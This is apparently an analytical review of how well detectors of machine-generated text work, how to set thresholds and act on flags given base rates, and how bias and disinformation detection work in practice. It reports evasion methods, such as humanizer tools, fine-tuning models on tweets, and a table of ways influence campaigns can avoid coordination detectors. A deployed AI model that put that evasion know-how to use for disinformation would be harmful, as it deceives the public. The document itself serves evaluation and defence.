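Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. In the template example, reaching an AUROC of 0.95 takes about 130 texts, but it would take more than 500 if the difference between the two rates were half as large. A longer document can help in the same way as more texts if we treat its sentences as separate samples.

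The simplest version of this argument assumes independent samples, but sentences in one document share a subject and a writer, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred separate texts. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for dependent samples. All the samples must come from the same kind of source, which isn't the case if a person writes half of an account's posts and a model writes the rest. The calculation describes the best possible detector, which uses the exact probabilities that people and the model would write each text. A real detector has to estimate these from examples, and if it was trained on text from a different model, testing it on more text may only make it more confident in a wrong answer.

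## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

What a flag means depends on how many of the checked texts are machine-written, a share known as the base rate. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones:

| | If 5% are machine-written | If 0.5% are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays | 500 | 50 |
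| Human essays | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong flags | 95 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 29% |

The detector and its threshold are the same in both columns, but in the second a flagged student is more likely to be innocent than guilty. The general rule is:

odds after a flag = odds before × (TPR ÷ FPR)

Here a flag multiplies the odds by 80. At a base rate of 0.5%, the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 80 to 199, which is a probability of 29%. For 95% of the flags to be right at that base rate, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.02% with no loss in the catch rate.

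Institutions rarely know their base rate. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*) estimated one by running GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost no applicants in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme prohibited AI.

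Each applicant submitted five essays, which also raises an applicant's chance of being falsely flagged. At an FPR of 1% per essay, an honest applicant has a 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. An institution that checks everything a person writes should therefore set its FPR limit per person.

### Fixing the tolerated error first

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that an institution first set a "policy cap", the highest error rate it will accept. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how much machine text each one still catches. This avoids comparing raw scores, since 0.9 from one detector may mean something quite different from 0.9 from another.

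They tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text. The 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, were novel excerpts, résumés, news articles, blog posts, and product and restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set. The table gives the lowest and highest TPR across the four models:

| Detector | FPR cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
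|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.9–99.1% | 99.7–99.9% | 99.7–99.95% |
| OriginalityAI | 48.7–92.5% | 77.0–99.2% | 86.3–99.6% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 97.1–99.8% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |

GPTZero's zeros result from how it scores text. It gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1, and its FPR was 0.71% at every threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. To meet a cap of 0.5%, it would have to flag nothing. A user who needs to adjust a threshold should check that the detector's scores are spread out enough for the adjustment to have an effect.

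The first column is less reliable than it looks because the corpus is too small to test a cap of 0.01%. A single false positive in 1,992 passages gives an FPR of 0.05%, which was Pangram's actual FPR in that column. As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on n human texts may still have an FPR as high as 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. A school would therefore need 300 essays from before ChatGPT, with none flagged, to support a claim that the FPR is at most 1%, and 30,000 to support a claim of 0.01%.

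### Text length and humanizing tools

Jabarian and Imas also set a threshold for each genre by maximizing TPR minus FPR. They then ran every machine-generated passage through StealthGPT, a humanizer, and scored the rewritten versions. The ranges below cover the genres in each group and all four models. Long texts are novels and résumés, medium ones are news and blogs, and short ones are reviews of about 80 to 130 words.

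| Detector | Texts | FPR | TPR | TPR after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Long | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pangram | Medium | 0–0.1% | 99.0–100% | 96.3–100% |
| Pangram | Short | 0.5–0.8% | 98.0–100% | 95.0–99.0% |
| OriginalityAI | Long | 0.1–0.3% | 99.4–100% | 90.1–97.6% |
| OriginalityAI | Medium | 0–0.3% | 97.9–100% | 92.6–97.7% |
| OriginalityAI | Short | 1.7–2.2% | 95.5–100% | 79.3–96.5% |
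| GPTZero | Long | 0–0.5% | 96.8–100% | 22.7–74.5% |
| GPTZero | Medium | 0.5–1.0% | 95.5–100% | 41.5–64.7% |
| GPTZero | Short | 1.0–2.4% | 93.0–99.5% | 32.2–44.0% |

The RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

On passages under 50 words, the FPR reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. The lowest TPR was 78% for Pangram and 56% for GPTZero, but these figures come from about nine news passages. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of the shortest texts.

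These results somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and a customer with unlabelled texts could not have found those values. Maximizing TPR minus FPR also gives one percentage point of false accusations the same weight as one point of missed machine text, which few schools or publishers would accept.

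In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), running machine text through a humanizer largely removed the high scores Pangram gave it. This result may not hold for other tools or genres.

### Independent tests in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. The three detectors caught at least 99% of the passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a basic prompt.

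The detectors did worse when the prompt included five passages by an author and asked for the same style. Pangram then missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. All three missed about a quarter or more of the scientific passages, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 by Gemini.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports an even better result, with Pangram and GPTZero correctly classifying 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark and 200 new texts by recent models. But RAID is public, so the detectors' developers may have trained on its human texts, and no errors in 200 human texts is still compatible with a false positive rate of 1.5%.

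Nakajima and Mizuno used the largest of these human samples, 5,000 abstracts, and measured an FPR of 0.02% for Pangram (95% confidence interval 0.0005% to 0.11%). They tested the same version as Epoch AI, but it missed far more of their machine texts than of Epoch AI's. A machine's rewrite of a person's abstract seems to be much harder to recognise than text it writes on a topic.

Some detectors give human writing much higher scores than others do. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five detectors. Pangram scored all ten at 0%, and Originality.ai scored none above 1%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, with 66% for an obituary of Joan Didion, and Sidekicker.ai gave every article at least 71%. A test of ten articles can reveal a very bad detector, but it is too small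 to establish that a detector is safe.

### The standard for a structural detector

The commercial products are trained classifiers, and they are not built to measure grammar templates or discourse relations. They set the standard that a structural detector has to beat. The next table applies the base-rate calculation to published results:

| Detector and test | TPR | FPR | Flags right at 5% base rate | At 0.5% |
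|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, rewritten abstracts | about 66% | 0.02% | 99% | 94% |
| RACE, rerun, any machine draft | 97.3% | 5% | 51% | 9% |
| StoryScope, narrative questions | about 98% | about 11% | 32% | 4% |
| StylOch, PAN 2025 | 85.0% | 12.4% | 27% | 3% |

The tests used different texts, so the table does not rank the detectors. The developers also did not choose these thresholds for accusing individuals, and a stricter threshold would make a larger share of the flags correct. But the table does show why a low FPR matters more than a high TPR when machine text is rare. Pangram missed a third of the rewrites, yet only its flags would be worth acting on. Even its share of correct flags drops from 94% to 75% if its true FPR is at the top of the confidence interval.

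A structural detector might still be worth using alongside a commercial one if it catches text the commercial one misses, such as scientific text in an imitated style, without adding many false flags. No published comparison seems to have tested this.

### Who is wrongly flagged

The best-known evidence of bias is a study of seven detectors by Liang and colleagues (2023), which appears in the thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. According to Mikros, the TOEFL essays were by Chinese students, and one detector flagged nearly 98% of them.

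Liang and colleagues traced the problem to vocabulary. The essays that every detector misclassified were more predictable than the rest. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their word choice, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. A detector that relies on predictability can therefore flag human writing because its vocabulary is limited.

Later tests show that the bias depends on the detector and the language. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had taken an English test. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, but it had flagged almost nobody in either group before ChatGPT, so most of that gap probably reflects real AI use. GPTZero gave the researchers free access but had no evident role in the analysis. In Czech, *Different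 Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers' essays were on average less predictable than native speakers' essays, the opposite of the English result.

The older, open detectors remain risky. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on documents that non-native speakers had sent to the editing company Wordvice, where one of the researchers works. On the documents from 2018 to 2022, the FPR was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, 93.1% for RoBERTa and 100% for a method based on the rank of each token. Part of this spread comes from the threshold, since the researchers converted every score to a common scale and applied a threshold of 0.5. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so the rates do not measure bias directly.

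Native speakers had edited every document in the study, and the company's rules forbade them to use AI for rewriting. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Human editing can therefore make a text more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector.

Genre also affects how often detectors flag a text. Mikros cites studies in which detectors were prone to flag literature reviews, presumably because of their formulaic style, and wrongly flagged up to 8% of manuscripts in some types of medical journal. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that the share of academic vocabulary in a text correlated with its Pangram score (0.35) and its GPTZero score (0.32). LLMs also favour academic vocabulary, so the correlation alone does not show that such words cause false flags.

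Formulaic writing could be a greater problem for detectors that count structure. Human-written medical reviews repeat grammatical templates more often than most models' versions do. Many students learn to write a thesis, three supporting paragraphs and a conclusion, and to open each paragraph with a claim that the following sentences develop. A parser would find many Elaboration relations in such an essay, and several studies associate Elaboration with machine-generated text. Courses in academic English may also teach the nominalisations and participial clauses that GPT-4o overused.

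This is an inference, because no published test seems to have measured how often structural detectors flag second-language writers or essays written to a taught plan. A school should run that test itself before it flags anyone, by scoring old essays from the same course and assignment.

### What to do with a flag

In 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, acted on flags at an unusual scale. They checked submissions to the position paper track, where the rules restricted the use of AI (NeurIPS, 2026). They rejected 178, or 18.4%, without review and requested evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123. Nakajima and Mizuno identify the detector as Pangram.

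The percentages imply about 967 submissions. Even an FPR of 1% would produce fewer than ten wrong flags, so most of the 178 flags were probably right. But that doesn't help the authors who were wrongly flagged. Asking for evidence, as the organisers did with the second group, is a small burden by comparison and gives them a way to respond.

Disputes are harder to settle when the first evidence is a detector score from someone outside the organisation. In 2026, readers reported that Pangram had scored one of the five winning stories of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize as 100% AI-generated. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, and the prize's organisers stood by it and noted that detectors are imperfect, while the Commonwealth Foundation said it was reviewing its selection process. Pangram's record on fiction makes such a score serious evidence, but a score of 100% does not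 mean a 100% probability that a machine wrote the story. That probability also depends on how many entrants used AI and how many stories the readers checked.

The Authors Guild advises publishers to disclose their methods, track their tools' current accuracy, and give authors a full chance to defend themselves. It holds that a publisher who cancels a contract based on a detector's result alone would be in material breach. The Guild represents authors, so it has an interest in caution, but the base-rate calculation also supports not canceling on a detector's result alone wherever machine text is rare.

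#### Using a structural explanation

Suppose a structural detector flags a student's essay for having eight participial clauses per 1,000 words. A teacher can count these clauses in essays the student wrote by hand in class. If the rate there is seven, the feature is part of the student's own style and the flag is much weaker evidence. If the rate is one, the teacher has a reason to ask about the difference. But at the flagged rate, a 500-word essay contains only four such clauses, and that count could easily vary by two or three.

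When an explanation is based on discourse relations, somebody should check that the relations in the parsed tree are really in the text, because a parser may get half of them wrong. If the explanation depends on a Cause relation that no reader can find, the institution should drop the explanation.

#### Looking for other evidence

Drafts, notes and a document's version history show how a text was written, which no detector can do. Asking the author why they chose a source or cut an argument can help too. An editor can also check for some problems, such as false quotations, and act on them without deciding who or what produced them. The Authors Guild describes a recent book about AI, *The Future of Truth*, in which the *New York Times* found more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations. The book's author acknowledged the errors and called them accidental.

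A reader's suspicion is weaker evidence than it may feel. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge whether essays were written by AI, using a sample in which GPTZero had classified about half as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were by AI, GPTZero had classified 67.8% the same way, so the officers' suspicion roughly doubled the odds. In the example with a 0.5% base rate, a reader's suspicion would raise the probability that a flagged text is AI-written from 29% to about 46%, if the reader and the detector make independent mistakes.

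Suspicion can also hurt applicants who are never formally accused. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and for GPTZero's verdict. An honest applicant whose writing resembles a model's can therefore lose out without learning why.

A second detector adds less than its accuracy suggests, for a similar reason. If two detectors each have an FPR of 1% and their mistakes are independent, both will flag about 1 in 10,000 human texts. But detectors' mistakes often overlap, as Nakajima and Mizuno's did, so a second flag may add little evidence that a text is machine-generated.

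#### When not to act

An institution should not act on a flag if its rules allowed the kind of help that could have caused it, such as editing or translation. It also should not act if the text is under 50 words, or if it has no error rate measured on comparable human writing in that genre. If the only evidence is a score and the base rate is low, the institution should investigate further or drop the matter.

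The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a student wrote the text. Detectors recognise some models much better than others, so a student whose text isn't flagged may have used a model that is harder to detect. An institution that punishes only flagged texts will tend to catch the people who did the least to hide their use of a model.

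## Using these detectors against disinformation

A school that checks an essay mainly wants to know who wrote it. People who monitor social media for disinformation usually want to know whether a claim is false and whether the crowd that seems to support it is real, and a detector of machine-generated text doesn't directly show either.

### Authorship, truth and the apparent crowd

Suppose these posts appear after a council closes an old bridge:

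| Post | Machine-written? | False? | Real people behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver repeats a rumour that the bridge has collapsed | No | Yes | Yes |
| A resident reports a crack, and an LLM corrects the grammar | Only edited | No | Yes |
| The council's software turns an official warning into a post | Yes | No | Yes, the council |
| One company runs 200 accounts that complain about the real delays, in text from an LLM | Yes | No | No |
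| Hired writers spread the collapse rumour from fake accounts | No | Yes | No |

A perfect detector would flag the council's warning along with the company's 200 accounts, and it would pass both versions of the false rumour.

The 200 accounts are an example of astroturfing, which *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) describes as creating a false impression of widespread support or opposition. The delays are real, so a fact-checker has nothing to correct. The posts mislead readers about how many people are posting, so evidence that a machine wrote them is more useful than a check of their claims. But Dawkins and colleagues point out that LLMs help people write in a language they do not know well, and a flag on a single post is not enough to distinguish such a person from a fake account.

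This confusion can be dangerous in an emergency. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) considers systems that search social media for rescue requests and damage reports. A system that rejects every post that looks machine-written may miss a real call for help that the sender had an LLM translate, while one that accepts every post that looks human will pass on rumours written by people.

### Single posts and fine-tuned models

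Dawkins and colleagues tested whether detectors can recognise machine-written posts when their creator takes simple, obvious steps to make them realistic. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022, 1,000 on each of 11 disputed topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They used two GPT-4o models and two small Llama models to generate 505,159 posts on the same topics. Some prompts asked for a paraphrase of a human tweet or ten variations on it. Others gave only the topic and the author's stance, which is probably closer to how an astroturfer would work.

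The researchers also fine-tuned each model on 800 or 2,000 other tweets, which were from 2019 and covered random subjects. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most three hours. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine posts, so guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the machine posts | RoBERTa trained on the same source | Binoculars, default threshold | GPTZero |
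|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one paraphrase of a tweet | 90.0% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o, variations on a tweet | 86.7% | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o, topic and stance | 99.9% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on 800 tweets | 72.3% | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 71.6% | 49.9% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, topic and stance | 99.0% | 64.5% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 83.8% | 51.7% | 49.8% |

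After fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets, the models wrote posts that GPTZero detected no better than chance. The larger model benefited more from fine-tuning, but GPTZero also failed to recognise posts from the one-billion-parameter Llama, which runs on very modest hardware.

The RoBERTa column shows a best case because, for most sources, Dawkins and colleagues trained the classifier on 6,000 human posts and 6,000 posts from the exact model it had to recognise. An investigator would not have such a set of posts from a campaign's model, because the operator has no reason to publish a fine-tuned model. When they trained the classifier on ordinary GPT-4o output instead, it scored 50.5% on posts from the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets.

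Training the detector on posts from the version fine-tuned on 800 tweets gave 69.4%, and using posts from fine-tuned Llama models gave 60% to 67%. The researchers conclude that posts from related models cannot replace posts from the actual model. For GPT-4o, though, the loss is only two or three points. The larger obstacle is that all these models were trained on the same collection of tweets, which an investigator would not have either.

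Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on authors' books, but left open whether a detector trained on examples of such text could recognise it. The experiment shows that, for tweets, such a detector partly succeeds. An accuracy of 71.6% on equal classes means that the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by about 43 percentage points, so the total variation distance between these posts and human ones is at least about 0.43. The posts are still distinguishable in principle, but not nearly well enough to judge a single one.

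People did worse than the trained classifier. In an online study, 250 participants correctly identified the source of a tweet 61.2% of the time when the machine tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o, and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version.

### The grammatical differences shrink too

Dawkins and colleagues measured many of the same grammatical features as Reinhart and colleagues. They define effect size as the chance that a random machine post scores higher on a feature than a random human post, minus the chance that it scores lower. Zero means no difference, and +1 means every machine post scores above every human one.

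| Feature | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPT-4o fine-tuned on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Present-tense verbs | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Nominalisations | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the grammatical differences. The main exception is hashtags, which the model used more than people did before fine-tuning and less afterward. This difference may have little to do with human style, since many of the human tweets came from collections gathered by searching for particular hashtags. To keep this from making detection easier in the tests, the researchers kept a pair of posts only if the machine's version met the same search condition as the human one.

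The grammatical cues in social media posts differ from those in longer texts, even before a model is fine-tuned. Ordinary GPT-4o used more contractions and first-person pronouns than people did, presumably because the prompt asked for a casual style. In student reports on statistics, both were signs of human writing. A classifier trained on essays could therefore mistake some signs of machine writing on social media for signs of human writing, and vice versa.

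Dawkins and colleagues did not test a template counter or a discourse parser, and a short post contains very little for either to measure. The invented post "Council closed the bridge again and nobody told us why" has ten words and so only five six-tag sequences, with almost no chance that one of them recurs. A parser would find two clauses and one relation between them, so nearly all of Kim and colleagues' motif features would be zero. Hashtags, odd spelling and missing punctuation probably also make taggers and parsers less reliable than they are on news.

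### Posts from disasters

Zhou and Zhan controlled more tightly for what the posts say. They took 3,000 human posts from nine disasters, among them Hurricane Harvey and an earthquake in Mexico, and made three more versions of each:

- the same post, proofread by an LLM that was only allowed to correct errors;
- a new post that a fine-tuned Qwen model wrote from a list of the facts in the original;
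- the machine's post with a touch of fear, sadness, anger or hope.

The first of these counts as human-written, like the original, and the other two count as machine-written. Each of the four versions averages between 13 and 17 words.

The researchers tested Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with five pairs of scoring models each. They also asked four LLMs whether each text was machine-generated and ran OSM-Det, a classifier built for social media. They set each threshold on 6,000 texts from 42 other disasters, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5%. For the first three methods, the table gives the version with the highest AUROC.

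| Detector | AUROC | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.517 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Binoculars | 0.492 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| LLM as judge | 0.517 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| OSM-Det | 0.521 | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| OSM-Det, final layer retrained on disaster posts | 0.817 | 28.1% | 1.7% |

Without retraining, the detectors performed at about chance level. OSM-Det did no better at its default threshold, flagging 39.0% of the machine-generated posts and 37.8% of the human-written ones.

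Part of the retrained version's large improvement came from traces of how the researchers had built the dataset. They had deleted usernames that the model invented, which left a bare "RT" (the mark of a reposted tweet) in 10.8% of the machine posts and none of the human ones. A simple classifier using seven surface features, such as the bare "RT", hashtags and length, separated original human posts from factual machine ones with an AUROC of 0.784. The retrained OSM-Det scored 0.733 on the same comparison, and only 0.594 after the researchers removed these traces from all the texts and trained it again.

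The results are mildly reassuring for people who use an LLM only to fix their spelling, because proofreading barely changed the scores. With Llama as its scoring model, for example, Binoculars flagged 1.8% of the original posts and 2.5% of the proofread ones. However, the LLM left more than half of the posts unchanged, and a detector that barely picks up machine-written text is unlikely to detect proofreading. The test did not include translation or heavier polishing.

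The dataset is also an extreme case. In 7% of the sets, the machine's factual post was identical to the proofread human one, so no detector could have told them apart. All the machine posts came from one small model, and no commercial detector was tested. But shorter posts would give detectors even less evidence, and most commercial products would perform poorly at this length. Pangram, for instance, requires at least 70 tokens.

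### Websites and emails of political campaigns

Longer texts suit detectors better. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected websites, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. They dropped texts under 70 tokens and ran the rest through Pangram:

| Texts | Number | Average length in tokens | Flagged as AI or mixed |
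|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign websites | 12,206 | 536 | 7.5% |
| Posts on X | 15,714 | 125 | 8.2% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 662 | 3.7% |
| All | 29,996 | | 7.6% |

Only one website disclosed that it contained AI-generated content.

Gueorguieva and colleagues checked their image detector against labelled images but did not measure Pangram's error rate on campaign text. They rely on other people's tests instead. If the error rates were known, a standard correction would turn the flagged share into an estimate of the true one:

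true share = (share flagged − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If Pangram catches 99% of machine text here and wrongly flags 1% of human text, the true share of machine text would be (7.6 − 1) ÷ (99 − 1), or 6.7%. If it performs as it did on rewritten scientific abstracts, catching about 66% of machine text and wrongly flagging 0.02% of human text, the true share would be 11.5%. The second case may be closer to the truth if many campaign workers have an LLM rewrite their own drafts. Running the detector on campaign pages from before ChatGPT would have directly measured the false positive rate.

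The researchers also combined AI text and images into a single measure, which rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and for both chambers of state legislatures. A constant error rate would distort this trend less than the estimate for either year. But the error rate may have changed, because campaigns probably switched to newer models during this period, and Pangram recognises some models much better than others.

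In spending records, 129 candidates reported paying for AI tools, and the detector flagged at least one item from about half of them. The paper reports that 54% had some detected content and 48% had none, but these figures add up to 102%, so at least one is wrong. Neither figure is strong evidence about how accurate the detector is, because most of the tools were for outreach and logistics.

These detectors don't measure disinformation. A candidate's web page represents a real candidate even if AI drafted it, and its claims may be accurate. Most of the state laws on AI in elections apply only to deceptive content, so correctly flagging a campaign's text as machine-generated would usually not show that the campaign had broken one.

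### Pooling posts by account

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes detecting suspicious content from detecting suspicious accounts and whole campaigns. Investigators can pool many posts from one account. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) runs two predictability methods, one of them Fast-DetectGPT, on every tweet from an account. It then gives a classifier the average, spread, maximum, and minimum of the scores, and the share of tweets that score above a threshold. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) also got its best results by combining several short documents.

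If its mistakes were independent, a detector that correctly classifies 71.6% of single posts, as in the best case for fine-tuned GPT-4o, would be right about 94% of the time in a majority vote over 11 posts. In practice the gain will be smaller, because the detector will repeatedly misjudge a person whose natural style resembles the model's. Pooling posts also cannot help a detector that has no signal, like most of those Zhou and Zhan tested.

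A detector that uses a single grammatical feature needs far more text. By a rough calculation that again assumes independent posts, a detector using only adverbs would need about 25 posts from ordinary GPT-4o to reach an AUROC of 0.95, and about 700 from the fine-tuned version. Few fake accounts write that many posts on one topic.

Grammar may be more useful for spotting a change within one account. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes StyloCPA, a method that looks for sudden shifts in the predictability or sentence structure of an account's posts. Such a shift can mean that the owner sold or automated the account, but it could also have a harmless cause, such as an organisation hiring a new press officer.

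How well any of these methods appears to work depends on the comparison group. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that benchmarks often exaggerate performance because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. It recommends comparing bots with people who post as often but do not coordinate with anyone.

### Looking for a shared narrative

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, gave up on identifying machine authorship and looked for signs of coordination. They collected 353,223 messages from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities about six sets of political events, such as the war in Ukraine and a NATO summit. Each source received a score:

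score = ¼ × (similarity of meaning + burstiness + shared phrases − variety of vocabulary)

To measure similarity of meaning, a program compares embeddings of the messages within a source. Burstiness is (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. A channel that posts exactly once an hour scores −1, and one that posts in sudden bursts scores closer to +1. For shared phrases, the program compares each channel's 100 most common three-word sequences with those of the other channels. If two channels share 20 sequences, their overlap is 20 out of 180 distinct sequences, or 0.11. The highest overlap in the study was 0.12. All four parts are rescaled to between 0 and 1 within each set of events.

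IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel, ranked first for four of the six sets. Rybar, also pro-Russian, came last among the Telegram channels every time, largely because the score depends partly on a channel's language. Rybar writes in Russian, so it shares almost no phrases with English channels, and Russian's many word endings make its vocabulary look varied.

The score also partly measures subject matter. One of the most widely shared phrases was "president donald trump", which any news channel would use. During talks between the United States and Ukraine, the top score went to a channel that translates reports about the war, probably because it posted in bursts about a single subject. The researchers had no list of channels known to be coordinated, so they could not calculate how often the score is right. They state that the method cannot prove that an LLM wrote a message.

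### Planting a campaign with a known answer

The same researchers later created the missing ground truth in *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026). They collected 1.07 million real messages from 195 Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, and planted machine-written campaigns among the messages from June and July 2025. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts pushing a made-up claim.

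| What the detector looks for | How a campaign can avoid it |
|---|---|
| The same text in two channels within an hour | Have the LLM reword every post |
| The same link in two channels within an hour | Leave out the links |
| Channels that post in the same two-minute periods unusually often | Spread the posts over six hours |
| Posts with nearly the same meaning within six hours | Push the claim less often |

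The first three detectors failed once a campaign took these steps. The detector based on similarity of meaning still caught the loud campaigns, including ones that mixed English and Russian, but not the quiet ones. It also produced more false positives for some political viewpoints than for others, which matters if a platform uses it to decide which channels to remove. Speed alone is also weak evidence, because about one in ten forwarded messages in the real data reached its new channel within roughly two minutes.

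None of these detectors counts grammatical templates or discourse relations. Looking for repeated structure across accounts is a reasonable way to try to expose a campaign, but no published test seems to have shown that it works. Its main advantage is that it can match two posts about different bridges, and it doesn't treat a shared interest in Donald Trump as evidence of a campaign.

These detectors will probably also run into problems. An LLM that rewords each post in a different voice will change much of its grammar. Honest channels that report casualties or missile strikes in a fixed format will share templates too, so a detector could flag them by mistake. Part-of-speech tag sequences from English and Russian posts are hard to compare because the two languages order and mark words differently.

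A researcher could test this with a planted campaign by counting templates in equal amounts of text from the planted channels and from ordinary channels that cover the same events, then checking whether the planted channels resemble each other more. The test should include a campaign written by a fine-tuned model, because Antonakaki and Ioannidis used an ordinary model whose style was still easy to recognise. In a related simulation, a classifier based on short character sequences separated that model's posts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

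### A documented operation

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian influence operation that spreads much of its material through CopyCop, a network of websites that look like news outlets. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, published reports on it in 2025. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 of the websites with 2,385 articles by journalists at the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France.

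The text analysis therefore came after the operation had been exposed, but it added evidence of how the operators worked. The most direct evidence needed no statistics, because parts of the prompts had ended up in the published articles. Icard and colleagues found such traces in 238 articles across 50 of the 84 websites. In one article, the model had left a ten-point checklist of its instructions, which included rewriting the source in French, leaving out the names of other media, condemning President Macron and speaking well of Vladimir Putin. The counts are approximate because an LLM searched for the traces and nobody checked its results against human labels.

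As further evidence, almost 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. A simple text search can find this repeated wording. The researchers did not look for repeated grammar or discourse relations.

One of their measures, the share of sentences containing a quotation, comes close to discourse structure. It was about 11% in the fake articles and 32% in the newspapers. Li, Sheng and colleagues had also found fewer Attribution relations in machine text. Here the checklist may explain the difference, since the operators had told the model not to mention other media. The comparison cannot separate the effect of machine writing from that of propaganda, because all the human articles came from mainstream newspapers.

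Insikt Group had concluded that the operators ran uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own computers. If so, no AI company could have seen the prompts or closed the account. To test this conclusion, Icard and colleagues used a method called RAIDAR, which has a model rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes. Models tend to change machine-written text less than human text. All three suspected Llama models changed the fake articles less than the newspaper articles, but so did Mistral and a model based on it, and the effect was strongest for Mistral. The result is consistent with Insikt Group's conclusion but does not show that the operators used Llama rather than another model.

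Whether a person or a model wrote the text hardly matters for some of the pages, because the network impersonated real outlets, including *Le Monde*, *Le Parisien* and *Ouest-France*. Each of these newspapers can confirm that it never published the article.
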